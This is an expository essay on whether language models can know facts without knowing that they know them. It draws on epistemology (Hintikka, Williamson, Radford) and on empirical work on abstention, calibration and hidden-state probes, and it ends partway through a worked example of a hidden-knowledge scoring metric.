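# Knowing Without Knowing That One Knows in Language Models

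## What knowing without knowing that one knows would be

According to the KK principle in epistemology, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Philosophers have disputed the principle since the early 1960s, mostly with people in mind. Large language models now provide a different kind of case, because they sometimes decline questions they can answer and at other times give false answers with full confidence.

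Suppose a user asks a model what year Elizabeth I of England died, and the model replies "I don't know". When the user insists on a year, the model writes "1603", which is correct. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests models with similar exchanges. It lets a model refuse questions on a first pass, then instructs it to answer the ones it refused, and most models rarely refuse again. In the Elizabeth example, the model may have known the date all along without knowing that it knew. But it may also have guessed correctly without knowing the date, or written "I don't know" only because of how the user phrased the question.

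The date comes from a human case that the philosopher Colin Radford imagined in 1966. A student, Jean, feels certain that he knows no English history, yet gives the right year for Elizabeth's death while feeling that he is guessing. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried a version on passers-by at a university. Their student, Kate, has learned the date but panics in the exam and writes "1603", thinking that she is guessing. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. Nobody was asked whether Kate knew that she knew, so the survey does not bear directly on the KK principle, but it suggests that many people will say someone knows something even when she would deny knowing it. That judgment is easy to make here because readers are told that Kate recited the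 date to a friend a few hours earlier. Researchers usually have no such story about a language model, so they have to work out from its behaviour and internal computations whether it had the date at all.

The KK principle is Kp → KKp, where K means "one knows that" and p is any proposition. David Hemp's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this form and a weaker one, on which someone who knows p is only in a position to know that they know it. The weaker form suits language models better, because a model that nobody has asked about its own knowledge has made no judgment on the matter, and that alone would violate the simple form. A model violates the weaker form only if it fails to recognize that it knows p even when asked, and still fails when the question is reworded.

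Knowing when Elizabeth died is first-order knowledge, which is knowledge of a fact about the world. Knowing that one knows the date is second-order knowledge. A KK failure occurs when someone has the first-order knowledge but lacks the second-order knowledge that should go with it.

### Measuring answers and confidence

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which researchers call sampling, the same question can get different replies. A model might write "1603" in seventy runs out of a hundred and some other year in the rest.

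The model computes these probabilities from the input through many layers. At each layer and each word position, it computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether the answer the model is about to give is correct. A successful probe shows that the hidden state carries this information, but not that the model uses it.

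The simplest way to learn how sure a model is of an answer is to ask for its stated confidence, which can be a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two other measures that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before there is an answer to judge.

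P(IK) is the closer of the two measures to second-order knowledge because it concerns whether the model can answer the question. Whether 1603 is the right year is a question about English history, even if the model itself proposed 1603. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged, however, that a model trained to predict P(IK) might learn only how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, which suggests a modest amount of self-knowledge in addition to a general sense of difficulty.

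These numbers mean little until someone checks them against the facts. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. A model that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another model might give 20% to each of its right answers and 10% to each of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but anyone who took its confidence at face value would think it knew almost nothing. A model can therefore have low confidence in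 its right answers and still be excellent at telling them from wrong ones.

Abstention is declining to answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, with replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Such a reply can contain both a refusal and the right answer, so a researcher has to decide which to count.

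### Having, producing, knowing and saying

The exchange about Elizabeth involves four things that are easy to confuse: having the fact, being able to produce it, knowing that one has it, and saying so.

A model has a fact, in a minimal sense, if it can reproduce the fact in at least one favourable context, such as after the opening of a sentence that was common in its training text. This is usually called an encoded fact. If the same model fails to produce the fact in answer to a plain question, that is a recall failure. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study that compares what models hold internally with what they express, documents an extreme case in which a model perfectly knows an answer, by the study's measure of internal knowledge, yet is very unlikely to generate it even once over many samples. "Knows" is a generous word here, because the model's computations contain something that favours the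 right answer, but the model can hardly ever use it in a reply.

Knowing that one has a fact is different from having it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such knowledge inside two versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known ones, for which the model got at least two attributes right, and unknown ones, for which it got every attribute wrong. They then decomposed the model's hidden states into many directions and found some that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name direction, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name one. These directions carry only coarse information about the model's own knowledge, because a model can recognise a player's name and still lack his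 date of birth.

Ferrando and colleagues also showed that these directions affect what the model tells the user. When they strengthened the unknown-name direction, the smaller model declined almost every question about unfamiliar names, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. However, the intervention also weakened the parts of the model that normally fetch a player's attributes, so it may have stopped the model from producing the fact as well as from reporting that it knew it. The refusal is therefore not clear evidence that the model had the fact and wrongly denied it.

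A model can refuse to answer without any check of what it knows. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, declines by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. Claude may therefore say "I don't know" merely because nothing inhibited the refusal.

### Three readings of the same refusal

A refusal followed by a right answer can be read in three ways. It may be a KK failure, in which the model knows the fact but does not know that it knows. It may be first-order ignorance, in which the model does not know the fact, even if some trace of it exists in the hidden states. Or it may be an elicitation artifact, an apparent gap in knowledge produced by the test's wording, answer options or scoring. The three readings predict different results when researchers vary the test.

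| Change to the test | KK failure | First-order ignorance | Elicitation artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on an answer, many times and in different words | Mostly the same right answer | Shifting answers, often wrong | Mostly the same right answer |
| Ask in several ways whether the model knows | It misses its knowledge every time | Low confidence, and rightly so | The verdict depends on how one asks |
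| Change the answer options or the scoring | Refusals may rise or fall, but the model still misjudges what it knows | Fewer refusals mean more errors | Refusals rise or fall while the ability to answer stays the same |

On the KK-failure reading, the model can produce the answer in ordinary conditions and use it, for instance to work out how old Elizabeth was when she died, but its judgments about its own knowledge miss this in every format. Failure on one awkward question is not enough to show this. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, took problems on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked the models to explain the choice. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models chose the explanation that the problem was unanswerable, although they often solved it once "Unknown" was no longer an option. Ling and colleagues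 interpret this as an introspective gap. But the models had only two explanations to choose from, their own incapability or an unanswerable problem, and neither would have been right for a problem that the model could solve. A better test would include the option "I could have answered this".

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests more directly whether a model's answers to questions about what it knows draw on its internal knowledge. It concludes that, for knowledge of language, they do not. The paper also raises a problem for more favourable results elsewhere. A model may predict its own replies better than it predicts another model's because the two models differ, not because it has access to its own states.

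The ignorance reading depends on whether the model's answers are stable. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a paraphrase with Hamburg. Much of the research they review credits a model with a fact if it gets a single wording right. The strictest definition they adapt from philosophy requires the model also to believe everything that follows from the fact, and nothing that conflicts with it. The choice of definition alone can decide a case. On a lenient definition, a single correct "1603" is knowledge and the earlier refusal starts to look like a KK failure, while on a strict one the model didn't know the answer and got it right by luck.

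The training method in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the label very loosely. It sorts questions by how often a model answers them correctly and labels those with a middling rate "the model does not know that it knows". But a middling rate would also be expected if the model did not know the answers, and the rate does not measure the model's judgment about its own knowledge.

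Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief as high confidence in a proposition compared with its alternatives. If knowledge requires belief in this sense, then a model whose confidence in 1603 is low on every measure does not know the date, so this is not a KK failure. A KK failure would require the model to assign a high probability to 1603 as the answer but give a low estimate of the chance that it knows the answer.

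The artifact reading has the most direct experimental support, because researchers can test it by changing the format. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right was above 75%. They abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. It is hard to believe that one line removed most of the models' knowledge or most of their insight into it. Ling and colleagues found a smaller effect with logic problems that have a true or false answer. When "Unknown" was an option, models chose it about a third of the time, and they chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" nearly as often.

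The same experiment also suggests that many refusals reflected real ignorance. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models answered about 66% of the problems they had declined correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If a model either can solve a problem or guesses at random, it could solve about 32% of these problems, since 32% plus half of the remaining 68% makes 66%. On that rough assumption, about two thirds of the refusals were reasonable, because the model could not solve the problem.

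### Why a confident error is a different failure

Now suppose the model answers "1613" at once and puts its confidence at 99%. Nobody can know a falsehood (Kp → p), so the model does not know that Elizabeth died in 1613. It also does not know that it does not know this. It therefore breaches negative introspection, the principle that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it (¬Kp → K¬Kp). It does not breach KK, because KK applies only to what someone knows.

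Negative introspection requires far more of a knower than KK does. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the logic of knowledge, accepted KK and rejected negative introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that someone who knows little cannot rule out a situation in which they have learned more, but once they have learned more, they can rule out the earlier situation in which they knew less. Negative introspection would require each situation to be possible from the other.

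The logic also shows how a confident error conflicts with negative introspection. Suppose an agent believes that it knows p when it does not. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know p. Since knowing something entails believing it, the agent also believes that it does not know p, which contradicts its first belief. An agent with consistent beliefs and perfect negative introspection could therefore never believe that it knows something false. People often do this, and a model does too if its 99% confidence amounts to a belief that it knows.

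A fault in recognising names could make a model decline a question it can answer or invent an answer to one it can't. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known-name direction in Gemma 2, the model stopped declining a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, and invented an answer. The opposite intervention made it decline a question about a real star player. Only that refusal raises the question of KK, because there was nothing for the model to know about Wilson Brown.

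In a mixed case, a model asserts a falsehood while it holds the right answer. Asked when Elizabeth died, it writes "1613", but a probe of its hidden states favours 1603, or it gives 1603 when the user words the question differently. One has to judge the two dates separately. The model has made a confident error about 1613 and breached negative introspection, but all three readings are still possible for 1603. If only the probe finds the right year, the model is probably ignorant of it in any sense that matters to a user. If the model gives 1603 under most wordings and errs under one, that wording probably caused the error. For a KK failure, the model would have to answer 1603 consistently elsewhere and still deny, in every format, that it knows when Elizabeth died.

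## Philosophical arguments for and against the possibility

Philosophers who disagree about the KK principle often have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) defends it for a kind so demanding that few human beliefs would qualify. Most of his critics are interested in ordinary knowledge, as is anyone who wonders whether a language model knows a date.

### Hintikka's strong sense of "know"

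For Hintikka, someone knows p if p is true in every situation that their knowledge does not rule out. In the formal version described in *Where's the Bridge?* (Hendricks and Symons, 2006), situation B is accessible from situation A if someone in A cannot rule out being in B. The KK principle, that anyone who knows p also knows that they know p, holds whenever accessibility is transitive, meaning that if B is accessible from A and C from B, then C is accessible from A.

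To see why, suppose that someone in A knows p. Then p is true in every situation accessible from A. By transitivity, these include every situation accessible from B, so the person would know p in B too. The same is true of every other situation accessible from A, so in A the person knows that they know p.

This leaves open whether anyone's knowledge has such a structure. Hintikka thought it does, because someone who claims to know p "in the strong sense" denies that any further information would change their mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument from a clarification he published in 1970. Strong knowledge requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once someone has it, no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing p. If someone's evidence left open the possibility that they do not know p, further inquiry could reveal that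 they do not know it. That would be a reason to stop believing p, since people should not believe what they do not know, so the evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out this possibility, and so it allows a person who has it to know that they know p.

One can question the step about belief, because it seems reasonable to believe that a train will be on time without knowing that it will. The argument's conclusion is also slightly weaker than KK, since someone can have enough evidence to know something without having drawn the inference.

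Hintikka thought that many philosophers used the strong concept, but he did not recommend it. He thought KK helped to show two problems with it, that conclusive evidence makes further inquiry pointless and that the standard is unrealistically high. Chen Bo's reassessment of the argument, available on PhilArchive, likewise ties Hintikka's KK to infallible knowledge and to agents who are perfect logicians. Language models are far from infallible or perfectly logical. A model that names Berlin as Germany's capital under one wording and Hamburg under another has changed its answer without any new information. It lacks strong knowledge of the capital, so KK does not apply to it. Hintikka's argument gives no reason to expect KK to hold for the looser knowledge that people usually attribute to models.

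### Why externalists expect KK to fail

Internalists hold that people can find out by reflection whether their beliefs have whatever turns true belief into knowledge. Externalists deny this. On Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process, and it may take an empirical study to find out whether a process is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows nothing about the process behind a belief may have no way of telling that the belief is knowledge. Training could put a language model in this position by making it good at recalling dates without giving it any information about its accuracy.

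But the KK principle does not automatically fail on an externalist theory. Okasha (2013), in *On a flawed argument against the KK principle*, finds an intensional fallacy in one standard argument that it does. The fallacy is to assume that two descriptions of the same thing can be swapped inside a phrase such as "knows that". Lois Lane knows that Superman flies but not that Clark Kent flies, though they are the same person. Similarly, even if knowing the date just is having a true belief about it that came from a reliable process, someone may know that she knows the date without knowing that her belief came from such a process. Bird and Pettigrew (2019), in *Internalism, Externalism, and the KK Principle*, examine this defence and a related one by Daniel Greco.

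A consistent reliabilist would also apply the theory to knowing that one knows, which would then require a reliable process that produces true beliefs about one's own knowledge. Whether a person or a model has such a process is an empirical question. Internalists cannot take KK for granted either. Segal, in *Knowing That One Knows*, gives a counterexample to it under the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

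### The margin-for-error argument

The most influential argument against KK, Timothy Williamson's, does not depend on reliabilism. It starts from the fact that people cannot distinguish very similar situations. Knowledge therefore needs a margin for error, meaning that someone who cannot tell their situation from a slightly different one knows p only if p is true in both.

Suppose someone's memory of a date can be in any of eleven states, from 0 (no trace) to 10 (perfect recall). They would answer correctly in states 4 and above. They know the date only if they would answer correctly in every state within two steps of their own.

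| State | Right answer? | Knows the date? | Knows that they know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No | No | No |
| 4 and 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 5 the answer is right only by luck, because it would have been wrong at 3. Knowledge begins at 6, where the answer is right in every state within two steps. Knowing that one knows requires the same margin, so every state within two steps must count as knowledge, which is true only from 8 up. Someone at 7 knows the date but doesn't know that they know it, because they cannot rule out being at 5, where they would not know the date. The same reasoning applies at 6, so both states are KK failures.

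To turn this into an argument against KK, suppose that KK is true and that someone at 10 knows the date.

1. By KK, they know at 10 that they know the date.
2. By the margin, they must also know the date at 8, which is two steps away.
3. By KK again, they know at 8 that they know the date, so by the margin they know it at 6.
4. Two more rounds of the same reasoning give them knowledge of the date at 4 and then at 2.
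5. But at 2 the answer is wrong, and nobody can know a falsehood.

KK, the margin and the assumption that someone at 10 knows the date cannot all be true. Williamson gives up KK. In his best-known version of the argument, a person feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up too slowly to notice a change from one millisecond to the next. He concludes that nobody can always tell whether they are in a condition that comes or goes gradually, and he takes knowledge to be such a condition.

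In the example, each further level of knowledge requires a better state. Only someone at 10 knows that they know that they know the date, and nobody reaches the next level. Some philosophers use the same idea to solve the surprise examination paradox, in which pupils argue that their teacher cannot give a surprise exam on any day of term. They rule out the last day, then the second-to-last, and so on back to the first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each step seems to require another level of knowledge about the first step, and at some point the pupils don't have the level they need.

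Williamson gives a more realistic example in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. A person looks from a distance at an unmarked clock with a single hand, and can judge the hand's position to within ten degrees. When the hand points straight up, she knows that it is within ten degrees of the top. But for all she knows, it is eight degrees past the top, and if it were there, she could not rule out that it was eighteen degrees past. So she does not know that she knows that the hand is within ten degrees of the top. Williamson argues that more complex models of the clock would still include cases of knowing without knowing that one knows, as long as they do not favour one position of the hand over another.

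Some critics deny that knowledge requires a margin for error. In an example from Neta and Rohrbaugh, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone drinks a glass of pure water and judges that it is pure. A person standing nearby would have poisoned it if she had lost the lottery, but she narrowly won. The drinker's belief could easily have been false, yet he seems to know that the water is pure. If so, people can know things they could easily have been wrong about, and the descent from 10 to 2 can stop at any step. Other defenders of KK build more complex models of knowledge in which it holds. Williamson notes that many of them share his broadly externalist outlook, so externalists disagree about KK.

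### What "nearby states" could mean for a model

A language model's nearby states could be those in which the question is slightly reworded. A model would then know when Elizabeth I died only if it also answered 1603 to slight rewordings of the question, and it would know that it knew only if the same held for slight rewordings of each of those. Sampling noise could also produce nearby states. If a model answers 1603 in seventy runs out of a hundred, the other thirty could count as ways it could easily have been wrong.

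The analogy is weak in several places. The example requires a scale with distances, but nobody has established which rewordings lie two steps from a question and which lie five. With sampling, the model computes essentially the same probabilities on every run, and only the software's random choice differs. Software that always picks the most probable token removes the variation, and it would be strange if that setting gave the model knowledge it had lacked. Rewordings are also easy to tell apart, since a model receives the exact wording of its question, whereas Williamson's observer cannot see the difference between two positions of the hand. The model may still lack information about how it would have answered the other wordings.

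The argument also predicts KK failures only near the edge of knowledge. It could explain why a model doubts an answer that it would get wrong if the question were reworded a little more heavily. It does not explain why a model would decline a question that it answers correctly under every wording anyone tries. This case would correspond to state 10.

### The unconfident examinee

Radford's story of Jean is closer to that kind of refusal. Jean, a French Canadian, insists that he knows no English history, but a man named Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean needs prompts, hesitates and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, but he gets five of the ten questions right, including the year of Elizabeth's death. When he hears this, he supposes that he learned the date on a Shakespeare course. Radford concluded that Jean had known the date all along. He later summed up his reason as "He remembers,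 so he knows" (quoted in Rose and Schaffer, 2012, *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*). Jean's right answers came from having learned and retained the dates, not from luck.

Five correct answers out of ten is far more than someone with no knowledge would expect to get when each answer could be any of hundreds of years. But a method that fails half the time is not very reliable. A reliabilist might deny that Jean knows the date if the relevant process is answering Tom's questions, but not if it is remembering this particular date.

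One reply to Radford is that Jean does not know that Elizabeth died in 1603 because he does not believe it, and knowledge requires belief. Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* presents a dilemma that leads to the same conclusion. If Jean has a good reason for his doubt, that reason undermines his evidence. If he has none, he is irrational, perhaps because of some deeper fault in his thinking, and it seems implausible to credit him with knowledge. The second case is less convincing when the doubt comes from momentary panic, which need not reflect a deeper fault.

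Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate, the student who panics in the exam, does believe the right date without realising it. She has no occurrent belief, meaning a thought that she consciously endorses. But she still has a dispositional belief, because the information is in her memory and presumably guides what she takes to be a guess. They argue that her panic masks this belief as careful packing masks the fragility of a glass, which is still fragile even though it does not break when struck. They also ran new versions of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's survey that directed people to this dispositional sense of belief, and most of the apparent gap between knowledge and belief disappeared.

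Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel hold that someone can know something without believing it, or at least without clearly believing it. The examinee was one of their five cases. In another, a driver has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly heads for it the next morning. Across the five cases, 77% of respondents attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. When asked in the abstract whether knowledge without belief is possible, 21 of 40 people said yes. The surveys cannot settle what knowledge is, but they show that Radford's verdict is not eccentric, which is all Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted from them.

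These replies have different consequences for KK. If the examinee lacks knowledge, the case is no counterexample to KK. If the examinee has a hidden belief and knows the date, KK may fail, but Kate is a poor example. She felt relieved when she saw the question because she knew that she had learned the answer, and her panic may have masked this second-order knowledge along with the date. Jean is a better example, since he sincerely denied knowing any English history before the quiz began, and nothing suggests that he had a hidden belief that he did. If knowledge does not require belief, Jean's denial is weaker evidence against KK, because he might also know that he knows without believing it, although Radford's story gives no sign of this.

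Blindsight is a related case from neurology. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when made to guess where an object in that area is or which way it is moving, they do far better than chance. Like Jean, they use information that they deny having. However, they usually get only coarse features right, and an experimenter has to force the guess, so it is debatable whether they know what is in front of them. Critics suspect that some of them see faintly but are reluctant to call it seeing. The same doubt arises about a model that answers only when a user insists.

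### What an abstaining model shares with Jean

A model that declines a question and then answers it correctly when pressed behaves much like Jean. Both disclaim the knowledge but give the right answer because of something in their past, which for the model is its training text. Radford's slogan seems to apply to the model if its answer is not a fluke, but a single correct "1603" is not enough to rule that out.

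The examinees' stories also include facts that researchers usually lack about a model. Readers know that Kate memorised the date and that she panicked. Researchers seldom know which texts taught a model a fact, or whether its refusal to answer reflects anything that deserves to be called doubt. Jean says he knows no history because that is how it seems to him, but a model may write "I don't know" because its training made refusal the default, as Anthropic found with Claude, or because the prompt offered that option.

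Ambardekar's own example may fit some models more closely. Saraswati works out in an exam that Elizabeth probably died in 1603. Her reasoning depends on identifying Samuel de Champlain as the "Father of New France", and she thinks her evidence for that is thin. She cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones, so she suspends judgment and writes "1603" only because she has to write something. Ambardekar argues that Saraswati's evidence is just enough for knowledge, so she knows the date without fully believing it.

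A model with a high response threshold, meaning that it answers only when its confidence is high, would resemble Saraswati, who judges her own evidence accurately but has a cautious policy about what to accept. If a model abstains for a similar reason, its refusal alone does not show that it has misjudged what it knows. To tell a cautious model from one like Jean, researchers have to measure its judgment of its own knowledge separately from its willingness to answer.

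In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine Agnes, who is unsure whether she "100-knows" that she has hands, which means having a hundred levels of knowledge of the fact. She declines to answer the question, and they conclude that she does not know the answer, because they assume that she never holds back an answer she knows. They can stipulate this about Agnes, but whether it is true of language models is in dispute.

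### Denying the knowledge

A defender of KK can respond to an apparent counterexample by denying that the subject has the first-order knowledge. Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this response using the case of Dudley, who says that he knows he has hands but does not 100-know it. Dudley says only what he believes, and he never believes what he knows to be false, so he does not know that he 100-knows he has hands. But KK implies that anyone who knows they have hands also knows that they 100-know it. A defender of KK therefore has to say that Dudley does not know he has hands. Goldstein and Hawthorne call this response consistent but "radically combative".

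This response works equally well against any example from a language model. KK is equivalent to the claim that whoever does not know that they know p does not know p. Stronger evidence that a model does not know that it knows p therefore gives a defender of KK more reason to say that the model does not know p. The defender can treat every alleged KK failure as ignorance of p, so no experiment could produce a counterexample.

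On this defense, a model that gives the right date under a hundred wordings but always denies knowing it would be as ignorant of the date as a model that has never encountered it. Researchers would still have to distinguish the two, since only one is useful to someone who insists on an answer, and the defender would have to call the difference something other than knowledge. In the eleven-state example with a margin for error, nobody reaches a fourth level of knowledge, even at 10, so a defender who accepts the margin has to deny that anyone knows the date at all.

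A milder variant divides a person into fragments, each with beliefs that satisfy KK. Dudley, for example, might have one set of beliefs in the philosophy classroom and another outside it. Similarly, one could say that a model knows the date relative to prompts that demand an answer but not relative to prompts that invite abstention. Goldstein and Hawthorne object that people can deny the higher levels of knowledge and assert the fact itself in the same setting. For example, Tim shouts about KK in the classroom while pointing to his hands. Models produce comparable replies, such as "I don't know the answer, but I suppose it might be 1603," although "suppose" here may express a guess rather than knowledge.

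### Being in a position to know

The other response is to weaken the KK principle. In *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, San considers the claim that whoever knows p could possibly know that they know it, and calls it a natural fallback. Many arguments against KK depend on obstacles that could have been absent, such as poor perception or the lack of a concept of knowledge. The usual fallback requires only that whoever knows p is in a position to know that they know it. Goldstein and Hawthorne roughly define being in a position to know something as meaning that one would know it if one believed it, with no change in one's evidence or reliability.

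On this version, many apparent KK failures in language models count as lapses of performance. Suppose a model denies knowing when Elizabeth died under a prompt that stresses caution, but reliably recognises that it knows under a neutral one. Under the cautious prompt, it was in a position to know that it knew but failed to do so, like a student who can do long division but slips in an exam. This explanation fails if the model's judgments about its own knowledge are unreliable under every reasonable prompt, because even if it came to believe that it knew the date, it would be right only by luck.

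How many cases this defence applies to depends on what may change about the model. Goldstein and Hawthorne hold reliability fixed, so they may allow a different prompt but not retraining. Training a model to predict its own success therefore does not show that, before that training, it was in a position to know that it knew. San's idea of possible knowledge has no such limit, and with a broad enough notion of possibility it would cover almost any model.

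The weaker principle still faces some of the objections. Williamson says his examples count against it too, because if the observer cannot distinguish two positions of the hand by looking, she is not in a position to know the difference by looking. In the eleven-state example, more effort would help someone at 6 only if it made them better at telling 6 from 4. San finds that a variant of the argument threatens even the claim about possible knowledge.

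Goldstein and Hawthorne add an objection that fits language models well. Suppose that belief requires a confidence of only 0.7, but Dudley thinks it requires 0.9. He is 0.7 confident that he has hands. He believes and knows that he has hands, but he denies that he knows it because he is wrong about how much confidence belief requires. Training could leave a model with a similarly strict idea of what "I know" means. Such a model might judge its chance of being right accurately and still deny that it knows. It would then be misapplying the word "know", and clearer instructions about the required confidence might correct this.

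San also considers pairing the weak principle, that whoever knows something could know that they know it, with a counterpart for ignorance, that whoever does not know something could know that they do not. San proves that, given some standard assumptions of epistemic logic, the two together imply full KK and full negative introspection. An ideal of honesty on which a model could always recognise both its knowledge and its ignorance is therefore much more demanding than it sounds, at least for agents as logically perfect as those in the proof.

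Accepting only the weak principle also means losing some of the reasons for accepting KK. It sounds odd to say "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." If people should assert only what they know, KK explains the oddity, because nobody could know both halves of the sentence. Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that the weak version cannot explain it, since someone in a position to know that they know may still not know it. They say the weak version has the same problem with coordination. Two generals who must attack together may each need to know that the other knows, and so on without end. KK automatically gives each general every level of knowledge about their own knowledge, while under the weak version they would have to acquire each level separately.

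### What could count as knowledge in a model

Whether a defender of KK can plausibly deny that a model knows a date depends on what knowledge requires. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They then asked 105 people, of whom 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists, to rate statements of the definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement.

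| A model knows a truth p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| It believes p and everything that follows from p, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| It believes p and there is a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in its training text | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Its "knowledge bank" contains p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
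| It believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| It probably believes p and the relevant things that follow from p, and these are true | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

None of these definitions requires a model to know that it knows, so all of them allow KK failures. Such failures are especially easy to imagine under the definition based on justification. Fierro and colleagues allow the justification to come from methods that trace an answer back to the training text, so researchers could find a justification that the model itself cannot report, as an externalist would expect. The definition with the most support in both groups, which requires the model to aim at the truth, is much harder to apply, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to test for this aim is an open question.

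The definitions can also give different results for the same model. In tests by Fierro and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under the first definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its beliefs conflict, but under the second it does, because it could explain step by step why they are. If it had declined to say whether platypuses are mammals, the refusal could have been a KK failure under the second definition and ignorance under the first.

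The survey also asked whether language models know anything now. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More respondents accepted that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The sample is small, and the questionnaire omitted the first definition's requirement of consistent beliefs, so the 49% who disagreed may have been rejecting a simpler view. The results still suggest that many philosophers would deny the first-order knowledge because they doubt that models know anything, not to save the KK principle.

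## Probes that read answers from a model's hidden states

When a model declines a question or gets it wrong, researchers can look for the right answer in its hidden states. If a probe finds the answer there but the model's own judgment misses it, the case may be a KK failure, depending on what the probe has actually detected. The main study of this kind is *Inside-Out*, by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google.

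### Scoring answers in pairs

Gekhman and colleagues do not judge a model by a single reply, because the reply can change with the wording of the question or with the way software picks tokens. They collect many plausible answers to a question, use the model to give each one a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

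K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (correct answers × incorrect answers)

A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is ranked correctly and 0 otherwise. K is defined as an average over all wordings of a question, but the experiment used one wording per question to save computation. K resembles AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question.

The value of K depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. The study used three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). The internal score is a probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. By the study's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

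One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 gave these scores to two correct and four incorrect answers, which form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
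| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them puts "Volvo" above three wrong ones and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting that probability for length lowers K to 2/8. Ranking by P(True) puts "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie counts as a miss. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

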